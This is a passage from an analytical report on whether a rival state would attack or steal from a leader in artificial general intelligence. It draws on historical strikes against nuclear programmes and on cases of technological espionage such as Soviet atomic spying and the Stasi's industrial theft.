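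Fearon, who wrote the 1995 paper, argues in a chapter of the volume edited by Kreps, Mitre and colleagues that AGI would not end mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons. A disarming strike must destroy nearly every weapon on the first attempt, and the attacker can never rehearse it under real conditions. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its control systems off outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups to make weapons of mass destruction and to undermine societies from within.

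Fearon is arguing for the zero in the example. He thinks the rival might lose markets and influence, and perhaps some territorial disputes, but could still deter anyone from destroying it. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore have little reason to risk a nuclear war, even if it had much to resent.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it does not answer Fearon's point about testing. However clever the system, the government using it would have to risk its own cities on an untested plan. A government might do that if it had remarkable faith in its new AI's predictions.

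There is a similar dispute about economic growth. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics, including Fearon, answer that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. This delay is important for the risk of attack because a state that invents a better weapon does not gain much power until it has built enough of them. A rival could see some of this production and would have time to respond in ways other than attacking.

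Mueller points out in the same volume that even if Fearon is right, a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could lead to an attack. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might feel an overwhelming need to strike first if it believed its deterrent was about to fail. Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, observes that this puts advocates of AI safety and national security in an awkward position. Governments ought to understand a technology that may change the world, but those convinced of its power are also the most likely to consider attacking to stop it.

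The contributors also disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Brundage thinks a headlong race is dangerous in itself because competitors will neglect safety and security. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states may misread each other's abilities and intentions. A faster and more open race could therefore be safer, in her view. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

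Kreps's argument addresses private information, Fearon's first cause of war, better than it addresses the commitment problem. More openness would help two governments agree on the facts. But agreeing that one of them would lose most of its power within a year would not make the other's promises more credible. In the example, a slow decline is much safer than a fast one, provided both sides can see it. Kreps assumes moderate transparency, which is hard to achieve with software that its owners can hide.

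### The case for a higher risk

Rendall and colleagues rate the danger higher than Burdette and Demelash do, although they start from similar doubts. Leaders may not take superintelligence seriously, which would make them complacent about its dangers but also less likely to fight over it. An attack might not stop a foreign AI programme. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

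They nevertheless think that either state might risk nuclear war to avoid a rival's decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. Their precedent is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The crisis is good evidence that a state will take such a risk, but weaker evidence that it will attack, because President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike and the crisis ended in a bargain. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, and the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Missiles ninety miles from Florida were also much easier to photograph, and to explain to the public, than a self-improving AI system would be.

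Rendall and colleagues' other arguments seem stronger, and most of them do not involve a deliberate preventive attack. AI is hard to measure, so each side might overestimate its own strength and expect to win a war. A government might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Military AI could shorten the time for decisions, and even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. An AI race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, where a crisis could turn into a war that neither side had planned.

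These are ways that misjudgement could lead to the same war. Burdette and Demelash mainly support the view that a planned strike on AI facilities is unlikely, but war between states that are racing to build AGI could be more likely than such a strike. It might be hard to tell afterwards whether the war had been about AI.

### Can the leader make restraint believable?

If the rival is afraid because it can't trust the leader's promises, the leader can try to make them more trustworthy, and it can also make an attack less attractive. Mueller groups the strategies into protecting AI projects, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance or rewards. In the example, protection lowers the rival's chance of success, threats raise c, and reassurance improves what the rival can expect if it waits.

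Burdette and Demelash favour protection through dispersed and hardened data centres with spare capacity. These defences should discourage an attack once they are in place, but may encourage one during construction, because the rival can see that an attack will be harder next year than it is now. Threats of retaliation work faster, but they do not address the reason for the rival's fear and may confirm it.

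Reassurance deals with the commitment problem itself. Mueller considers technology-sharing agreements as one form of it. If the leader shared enough of the breakthrough, the rival's power would fall less, and the leader would not need to promise good behaviour for ever. In the example, the rival's chance of victory would have to stay above about 0.43 for peace to hold when the losses from war are small. Any government would find it hard to defend at home a decision to give an adversary so much of its advantage.

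Patell and Guest examine how the United States could commit itself to restraint without giving up its lead. The hardest case is an adversary that is very confident both that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it will want to use that advantage against them. Reassuring such an adversary might take considerable policy effort and technical breakthroughs. Patell and Guest think adversaries are more likely to be unsure of both. The commitment would then only have to be credible enough to keep the rival's fear below the level at which it would start a war, and that level should be high when the war could be nuclear.

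Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that AGI could enable states to make binding commitments, which would remove the problem that makes a rising power dangerous. But the rival would have to trust a system that the leader had built, and do so before the leader's advantage became decisive.

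## How often have states attacked a rival's weapons programme?

Nuclear programmes are the best historical test of whether fear of another state's new technology leads to an attack. Governments have feared few technologies more, and many of the records are now open to historians. More than twenty states have explored or pursued nuclear weapons. Only four of them are known to have had their facilities attacked while they had no bomb: Nazi Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran. All nine states that have nuclear weapons today built them without such an attack.

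None of the four targets has acquired a bomb, but this is weak evidence that attacks work. Germany was far from a bomb and lost the Second World War. Iraq's programme survived an Israeli raid in 1981 and ended only after the 1991 Gulf War, when UN inspectors dismantled what remained. Attackers may also prefer programmes that are easy to stop.

### The statistical evidence

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) lists every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear facilities. It includes only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons, and uses statistical analysis to identify what made a state likely to become a target.

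States have not often attacked a rival's weapons programme. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 and describes about ten other plans that governments considered but dropped. Most of the attacks happened during wars that had started for other reasons. Iraq, for example, repeatedly bombed the Iranian power plant at Bushehr in the 1980s as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry.

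The two researchers found that a state was more likely to attack, or consider attacking, if it had already fought the target, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two states had very different foreign policies. They take all three as signs of how threatened the state would feel if the target had a bomb. Israel bombed the reactor of Iraq, which had fought it in 1948 and 1973, but did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, although Algeria was far from friendly. In Fuhrmann's survey, every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although democracies such as Britain, France and India also built the bomb.

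In a 2009 version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no evidence that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. But Fuhrmann's survey includes plans that such fears helped to stop. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and Indian officials worried that the world would condemn a raid on Pakistan.

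The two findings may be compatible. A government that plans a raid and then abandons it out of fear still counts as having seriously considered one, so an analysis that groups plans with attacks could miss the effect of fear at the last stage. The study also left out targets with nuclear weapons. It therefore cannot show whether the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attackers, which is what matters between the United States and China.

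In 2020 another team reran Fuhrmann and Kreps' analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of past violence. That rules out an error in the calculation. But there are so few cases that judging a handful of them differently might still change the result.

### Norway, Iraq and Syria

The first target was the Norsk Hydro plant in German-occupied Norway. It made heavy water, which German physicists wanted for a reactor. British commandos tried to reach it in 1942 and failed. Norwegian saboteurs trained in Britain blew up the production equipment in February 1943, but the Germans had it working again within months. That November, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant and set production back a few more months. When the Germans tried to move the heavy water to Germany in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

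The Allies needed several operations over more than a year to shut down a single plant, even though they were already at war and so did not risk starting one by trying again. The German programme was also less dangerous than they believed, because the authorities had given up in 1942 on building a bomb in time for the war.

Israel's two raids were quicker. In 1977 Israel asked Iran to join it in striking Iraqi nuclear sites, but Iran declined. After Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, Iran bombed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad, but did little damage. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied Osirak for peaceful purposes only, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, were monitoring it under safeguards.

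In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush later wrote that the US air force could have destroyed the target easily, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would have caused "severe blowback". Few leaders condemned the Israeli strike. Syria bulldozed the ruins and is not known to have built another reactor.

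### Did the Osirak raid backfire?

Many scholars think that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor made Iraq more determined to get a bomb. According to RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak* (2012), Saddam Hussein started a well-funded weapons programme three months after the raid and hid it from the IAEA, and nine years later Iraq was close to producing a bomb. The article quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who sees no evidence that the raid delayed Iraq and suspects it may have sped up the programme. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, also doubts that the raid caused much delay, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

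Defenders of the raid can reply that without its reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder, and that it still had no bomb in 1991. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto the harder route.

The dispute is about what Saddam would have done with the reactor if Israel had not bombed it. The raid gained Israel several years if he would have diverted plutonium from the reactor during the 1980s, but if inspectors and French technicians would have stopped him, it provoked a secret programme for little gain. Nobody can settle this, but Braut-Hegghammer's evidence from inside Iraq makes it hard to call the raid simply a success. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, warns more generally that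 a strike may halt a programme for a time but drive it underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

### Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

Stuxnet was a computer worm, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It changed the centrifuges' speed while showing their operators normal readings. Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, roughly a tenth of those installed. The worm also spread beyond the plant, and security researchers discovered it in 2010. Outside estimates of how long it delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from almost nothing to about two years. Iran did not respond with military force, although Iranian hackers later attacked American banks.

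The open attacks came much later, on 13 June 2025, when Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign that the United States joined. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants at the centre of Iran's programme, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the bombing had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years.

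The strikes also deprived the outside world of most of its knowledge of the programme. Before them, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They had recorded 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Since June 2025 Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, and the IAEA cannot say where the uranium is. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing started, and the IAEA still does not know the plant's exact location.

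For its report of 27 February 2026, the UN nuclear agency had little evidence except satellite images. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), these showed regular traffic near a tunnel at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, and activity at Natanz and Fordow whose purpose the agency could not confirm. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again the next day and hit more nuclear sites.

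The latest assessments suggest that the physical damage has lasted. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) reports that Grossi told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities since June 2025. Tulsi Gabbard, the former US director of national intelligence, had told Congress much the same about enrichment earlier in the year. But neither statement gives the length of the delay, and satellites could miss a small underground plant. In November inspectors still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Iran says it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack again. In September the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog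 urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

The attackers appear to have stopped enrichment at the known plants for well over a year, but they can no longer tell how close Iran is to a bomb. That uncertainty may have made the second war easier to justify. President Trump said the war was necessary to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, although most experts thought Iran was years away from one. His secretary of state gave other reasons, such as Iran's growing stock of missiles and drones.

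### The Soviet Union in the late 1940s

The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949, and some Americans wanted to use force to keep it. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm and trusted ally. President Truman never adopted the idea.

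NSC 68, the 1950 report that called for more military spending, considered preventive war and rejected it. The report argued that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Truman said publicly in September 1950 that the United States did not believe in preventive war. Some American officials and officers kept calling for it, but the Eisenhower administration also formally rejected it in 1954.

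Poor American intelligence may also have contributed to the restraint. The government thought it had more time than it did because the CIA's forecast was mistaken, and it knew too little about the Soviet plants to be confident of destroying them.

### China in 1963 and 1964

President Kennedy came closer to ordering an attack. He worried that a Chinese nuclear test would be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace what he and his advisers considered. Kennedy's arms control director, William Foster, recalled him musing that an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple.

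Kennedy first sought Soviet help against China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 his envoy, Averell Harriman, asked Khrushchev whether he would act against it or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and said that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained. Kennedy's advisers then turned to Taiwan, whose government wanted to send commandos. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, where the CIA suspected a plutonium reactor, without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles. Meanwhile the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, drew up a plan for a conventional air attack. The plan needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack.

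In April 1964 a State Department official, Robert Johnson, completed a secret study of the options. He saw some benefits in an attack, since it would remove a reason for India, and perhaps Japan, to build a bomb. But he found stronger reasons against it:

- The United States might not know about all the important sites.
- An attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences.
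- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.
- An unprovoked attack would do great political damage.

Johnson had also argued in an earlier study that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because China would remain much more vulnerable to the United States than the United States would be to China. This made an attack look like an unnecessary risk. If he had shared Kennedy's view of the threat, he might have weighed the same military problems differently.

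President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers met on 15 September 1964 and decided it would be better to let China test a nuclear bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They did not rule out attacking if war broke out for another reason, or approaching Moscow once more. Ten days later, the Soviet ambassador said that a Chinese bomb would not matter much. China tested on 16 October. Johnson's election campaign and his wish to avoid a war with China over Vietnam probably influenced him too.

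Robert Johnson was right to worry about the targets. The CIA assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium and watched Baotou closely. The bomb used enriched uranium, which the plant at Lanzhou had been producing since January 1964, when American analysts still thought the plant was unfinished. A successful raid on Baotou would have left Lanzhou untouched.

### China in 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union had stronger reasons to fear China. The two countries' troops fought on their border in March 1969, and by then China had tested atomic and hydrogen bombs. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow attacked Chinese nuclear facilities. Fuhrmann says that Soviet leaders seriously considered a strike, but Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow intended to carry one out.

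The Soviet reasons for holding back are much less well documented than the American ones. Moscow may have been using the threat to push China into border talks, which began that October. It may also have doubted that it could destroy every Chinese weapon, or feared a long war against a huge population. Historians would need fuller access to Soviet archives to choose between these explanations.

### What separates the attacks from the rejected plans?

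The table compares these cases with two more from Fuhrmann's survey. India repeatedly considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid but then called it off. In 1994 the United States considered striking North Korea but negotiated a deal instead.

| Target | Did it have nuclear weapons? | Had it fought the attacker? | Where was the programme? | Outcome |
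|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1942–44 | No | Yes, at war | One main plant | Attacked |
| Iraq, 1981 | No | Yes | One main reactor | Attacked |
| Syria, 2007 | No | Yes | One reactor | Attacked |
| Iran, 2025 | No | Yes, exchanges of strikes with Israel | Several sites, mostly known | Attacked |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Not until 1949 | No | Mostly unknown sites | Not attacked |
| China, 1963–64 | No | Yes, in Korea | Several sites, poorly understood | Not attacked |
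| China, 1969 | Yes, a small number | Yes, on the border | Several sites | Not attacked |
| Pakistan, 1980s | None declared | Yes | One main plant | Not attacked |
| North Korea, 1994 | Uncertain | Yes | One main complex | Not attacked |

Past fighting appears in eight of the nine rows, including four in which no attack followed. It seems to better explain why a government starts planning an attack than whether it carries one out. A single known site makes a raid easier, as in Iraq and Syria, but Pakistan's programme also had one and was not attacked. Iran's programme was attacked even though it was spread across several sites.

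None of the attacks in the table was against a state with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's survey includes one partial exception: Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, when Israel was widely believed to have the bomb. But the two states were already enemies in a wider war, and the missiles missed by a long way. A nuclear arsenal therefore looks like strong protection, although some potential targets without one also escaped attack.

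Those targets could hurt the attacker in other ways. Soviet armies could have overrun western Europe, China could have attacked Taiwan, and North Korean artillery could have shelled Seoul. Iraq, however, was fighting Iran in 1981 and could do little to Israel. Syria chose not to respond in 2007. Iran did fire missiles at Israel in 2025, but its allies in the region had suffered heavy losses the year before, and the attackers evidently thought they could bear its response.

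The ability to retaliate thus fits these nine cases better than any of the three features in the table. Nine well-known cases are not a fair sample, and the explanation is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann and Kreps' statistical result. Still, the American documents of 1950 and 1964 show officials citing retaliation as a reason not to attack. The study behind *Replication Data for: Unfair Fights* reaches a compatible conclusion. Its model and analysis suggest that a shift of power is more likely to cause preventive conflict when the rising state starts out much weaker than its opponent, and that a state approaching equality is in less danger than scholars long assumed. The United States and China are much closer to equality than Israel and Syria were.

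Would-be attackers also tended to look for partners, perhaps to share the blame as well as the work. Kennedy approached Moscow, India approached Israel, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help against a South African nuclear plant. Most of these requests failed, and Israel was unusually willing to act alone.

### How far the nuclear record applies to computing

This report is about an attack by a state that is behind, but in most of the nuclear cases the state that was ahead attacked or planned to. Israel was ahead of Iraq, Syria and Iran, and attacked their nuclear programmes to keep them from catching up. The American plans against the Soviet Union and China had the same purpose. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. When the United States alone had the bomb, the Soviet Union responded by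 building its own. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967 but did not. The Allied raids in Norway are the clearest case of states attacking to stop an opponent from getting the bomb first, and they took place during a world war.

If a rival attacked in response to a breakthrough in AI, its target would be a state that was already ahead and had nuclear weapons. The closest precedents are the Soviet threat to China in 1969 and the American debate about the Soviet Union after 1949, though in both the would-be attacker was the stronger side. Neither led to an attack. Two cases are too few to support a precise probability, but they give no reason to expect an attack.

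The finding about autocracies comes mostly from attacks by Israel and the Western powers, which may find autocracies more alarming than other governments do. It may therefore be a poor guide to whether a Chinese breakthrough would be in more danger from the United States than an American one would be from China. Chinese leaders are unlikely to find an American breakthrough less alarming just because the United States is a democracy.

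Civilian use would probably give an AI project only limited protection. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor and Bushehr was meant to generate electricity, yet both were attacked. Iraq went on bombing Bushehr despite an IAEA resolution against strikes on nuclear installations, and Iran struck data centres during the war in 2026. However, a large data centre may serve millions of customers in many countries, possibly including the attacker's own, so an attack on one could make more enemies than Israel made by bombing Syria's unfinished reactor in 2007.

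The record is also incomplete. Foster's account of Kennedy's remarks stayed secret until 1994, and in 1988 Kennedy's former national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, dismissed the discussions about China as mere talk. Burr and Richelson could not find out what the joint American and Taiwanese planning group had done. Governments have probably considered other attacks that no historian knows about, so they may have rejected a larger share of their plans than the known cases suggest.

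Covert sabotage is even harder to count. If Stuxnet had not spread, Iran might have kept blaming faulty centrifuges, and the attack would be missing from the record. Other operations may have passed for accidents. Historians can be fairly sure that no state has secretly bombed a nuclear-armed state's reactors, but they cannot be as sure that none has tampered with such a state's equipment. A rival that wanted to damage a foreign computing project would have good reason to try tampering first.

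## What have states gained by stealing a rival's technology?

Stolen American designs helped the Soviet Union end the American nuclear monopoly. No other theft is as close a parallel to a state facing a rival's decisive breakthrough. Soviet and East German spies later collected Western computer technology on a larger scale, but with poorer results.

### The atomic bomb

Soviet spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project to Moscow, according to the historians John Haynes and Harvey Klehr and the former KGB officer Alexander Vassiliev. Guive Assadi cites their figure in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of what the spying achieved. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were spies, but a few of the spies had access to its central secrets. The two most important were Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain from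 the Nazis, and Ted Hall, who was 19 when he offered to spy for the Soviet Union.

The design of the plutonium bomb was the most valuable thing they supplied. The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, as the Hiroshima bomb did. This doesn't work with plutonium, so the Nagasaki bomb used explosives to squeeze a plutonium core inwards. Squeezing also reduces the amount of material needed, to a quarter if the density doubles.

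The plutonium bomb design mattered more because the United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore. The Soviet Union's poorer ore was good enough for reactors that made plutonium, but separating enough uranium-235 from it for a simpler bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Controlling the ore could have delayed the Soviet programme for longer if the two countries had also kept the plutonium design secret. Assadi suggests that controls on AI chips and the protection of AI secrets may depend on each other in the same way.

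Fuchs and Hall independently sent the Soviet Union the implosion design. The two versions matched, which gave Soviet scientists some confidence that the Americans had not planted a false one. The scientists had reason to fear execution if their first test failed. Other spies supplied plans of the Oak Ridge uranium plant and data on a Canadian reactor.

The Americans revealed a good deal about the atomic bomb themselves. Five days after Hiroshima they published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. General Groves accepted this partly because a single approved account would define what former employees and journalists could discuss. Michael Gordin, whom Assadi cites, describes how the Soviets used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a primer for thousands of new engineers. The report left out important details, some of which the Soviets obtained through espionage.

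Spies could not supply the plutonium. The first bomb needed about six kilograms of it, and the material one spy sent was 162 micrograms of uranium-235. The Soviet Union had to find ore, build reactors and chemical plants, and train people to run them. It also lacked some of the Americans' tacit knowledge, which 10,000 pages could not fully contain. Some spies who had worked on the project later moved to the Soviet Union and could have passed on this knowledge in person, but the authorities did not trust them enough to use them fully.

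### How much time did atomic espionage save?

David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built an atomic bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. It tested one in August 1949, so by his estimate spying saved it two or three years and may have shortened the American monopoly from six or seven years to four. He also stresses that Soviet scientists could use the stolen material only because they were already so advanced.

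Gordin is less sure that the Soviet Union saved any time. Its scientists repeatedly checked the stolen data and adapted it to their own conditions, which may have taken as long as doing the work from the start. But he grants that they "surely saved much uncertainty". Assadi finds a saving of two or three years plausible, because checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, though he thinks Holloway's figure is probably a subjective guess. Assadi's view seems more likely, since the first Soviet bomb was a copy.

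Even a small saving of time may have mattered. Stalin had earlier refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South, fearing that the Americans would intervene, and he agreed in 1950 partly because he thought his bomb would deter them. Assadi concludes that without espionage the Korean War might have come later or not at all. But Stalin had other reasons to change his mind. The Communists had won the civil war in China and American troops had left South Korea, so it is hard to say how much the bomb influenced his decision.

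### Copying the IBM System/360

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet industry was then making several incompatible machines with little software. At the end of the 1960s the Soviet government decided to base a new range, the Unified System, on IBM's design and to build it with its allies in eastern Europe. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the fastest Soviet computer, opposed the decision. He and others preferred to develop Soviet designs or work with the British firm ICL.

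The engineers designed their own circuits to obey the System/360's instructions, which published manuals described, rather than copying IBM's machines part by part. This let them run IBM's software, which they used without permission. East Germany was an important partner. By 1970 its experts had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen Western computers, including a System/360, and by 1973 the Dresden firm Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year.

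The first Unified System machines appeared in 1972, eight years after IBM's announcement and two years after IBM announced the next generation. Much of this delay was inherent in copying, because a copier can't start until the original exists, and must then obtain it, understand it, adapt it to local parts and organise production. If computers double in performance every two years, a copier that stays eight years behind will always sell machines with a sixteenth of the performance of the newest originals, even if it works as hard as the leader.

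The lag would have been shorter if Soviet factories had been better at making reliable chips and disk drives. They could not learn from a stolen drawing how to keep a production line clean or make fewer faulty parts. Soviet customers also had little power to punish a poor supplier. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) argues more broadly that the Soviet Union had trouble absorbing what it stole, and that its acquisitions often led to dead ends. Copying also moved engineers away from original designs, so fewer people were learning how to produce new ones.

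Still, some defend the decision, mainly because of the software it provided. IBM had spent around 5,000 person-years on the System/360's main operating system alone. By making compatible machines, the Soviet bloc got that system and thousands of other programs for very little, and its members could exchange programs. Soviet designers also continued to develop original machines for some military purposes, including missile defence.

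The choice to copy looks sensible if the alternative was another set of incompatible machines with little software, which is roughly what Soviet industry had produced so far. The government needed many usable computers for its factories and ministries, and copying provided them. It was a poor way to overtake IBM, but Lebedev's approach might not have achieved that either, since it would have relied on the same factories.

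### The Farewell documents

Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who helped evaluate stolen technology, gave French intelligence about 4,000 secret documents in 1981 and early 1982. The French called him Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981.

Western governments learned from the documents how systematic the collection was. Soviet ministries listed the technology they wanted, a central commission approved the lists, and the KGB and other agencies tried to obtain it. In 1985 the American government reported that the ministries made more than 3,500 requests a year and that the collectors met about a third of them.

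The West expelled spies and tightened its export controls. France alone sent home 47 Soviet officials in 1983. The United States also used the lists to plant faulty goods. Gus Weiss, who worked on the operation at the White House, later wrote that altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and defective plans disrupted chemical plants. A more famous story, that doctored software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982, rests mainly on the memoir of one former American official, and nobody has confirmed it.

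Weiss was one of the people responsible for the operation he describes, and it is hard to know how much damage the faulty goods did. But a state that suspects such a trick has to check everything it steals, as the Soviet bomb designers did, and that uses up some of the time the theft was supposed to save.

Tighter export controls had a drawback for the West as well. The communist states had been stealing technology partly because they could not buy it, and as the embargo grew stricter in the 1980s, East Germany relied more heavily on its spies.

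### How much did East Germany gain?

East Germany is a rare case where the gains from stealing technology can be measured, because a database kept by the Stasi, the state security ministry, survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information, almost all that the Stasi's informants in the West delivered between 1968 and 1989. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the database to estimate what the spying was worth to the East German economy.

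Each entry in the database has a date, a source and some keywords. In their 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign the information to 16 branches of industry. Computers and electronics received by far the most, about 100,000 pieces. They then estimated each branch's total factor productivity (the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain) in both East and West Germany.

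Their main test asked whether the gap between the two countries shrank faster in a branch after the Stasi had obtained more information about it. In simplified form:

change in the gap over the next three years = ρ × (information received in the past three years ÷ output) + other factors

The other factors included the initial gap, the difference in patent applications, and fixed differences between branches and between years. A negative ρ means that espionage narrows the gap. The working paper estimated ρ at −0.049, with the gap measured in logarithms. West German industry was on average about 2.8 times as productive as East German industry. In a branch with that gap, one standard deviation more information would have reduced the ratio to about 2.6.

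The Stasi chose what to steal, which could have biased the results. It might have spied most on branches that it expected to catch up anyway, or on those that were falling behind. Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked separately at changes in the flow of information that the Stasi probably did not plan, such as those after a productive informant stopped reporting. These estimates showed a larger effect, if anything. Stasi spying should not have helped other countries catch up with West Germany, and when Glitz and Meyersson checked 18 other developed countries, they found no overall effect.

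The published version concludes that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. On the working paper's figures, that means East German industry was about 35 per cent as productive as West German industry, rather than about 30 per cent. The gain was real and apparently cheap. The last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence service put its yearly operating budget at 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks. By the late 1980s, the Stasi valued the benefits of its technical espionage at more than 1.5 billion East German marks a year. Both figures come from the spies, and the budget leaves out many costs.

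East Germany stole most in electronics, the fastest-moving industry, but the theft only slowed its decline relative to West Germany. West German productivity in electronics was 376 per cent higher than East German productivity in 1972 and 416 per cent higher in 1989. According to the working paper, the 1989 gap would have been 562 per cent without the spying.

Spying helped most in the branches where East Germany was already close to the West. In those where it was furthest behind, the estimated effect was so small that it might have been zero. Most of the gain seems to have come from items the Stasi rated "very valuable", which made up under 3 per cent of those it rated. A state may therefore have to steal a lot of useless material to find the pieces that matter.

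### The cost to East German research

Branches that received more stolen information went on to apply for fewer patents. For each extra piece of information per million euros of output, patent applications fell by about 0.12 per million euros, compared with an average of 0.31. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, and a firm that had copied a Western product had good reason not to describe it in a public document. But the drop fits the conclusion of the historian Kristie Macrakis, who studied the same archive and argues that the whole effort ultimately failed. In her view, the secrecy that high-tech spying needs conflicts with the openness that good science needs, and the money spent on stealing left less for inventing.

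Georgia Tech, Macrakis's university, reports that she welcomed Glitz and Meyersson's new study for putting numbers on what she had already found. The two accounts still reach different verdicts, partly because they use different standards. Glitz and Meyersson compare East Germany with a hypothetical East Germany without spies, and by that standard the spying looks like a success. Macrakis judges it by whether it produced a healthy high-technology industry, which it did not. Meyersson accepts much of this. OODA Loop, a security news site, quotes him as saying that espionage is "not a strategy to become a world leader".

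East Germany's effort to make a one-megabit memory chip illustrates the problem. In November 1986 the head of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples. In 1988 the Stasi's sources delivered manufacturing information and a sample chip, and the firm presented its own version that September. East Germany never mass-produced the chip, while Japanese companies were already making it by the million. According to Macrakis, East German espionage reached its limit in advanced computing, after successes such as copying the System/360.

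### Can a state copy a stealth fighter?

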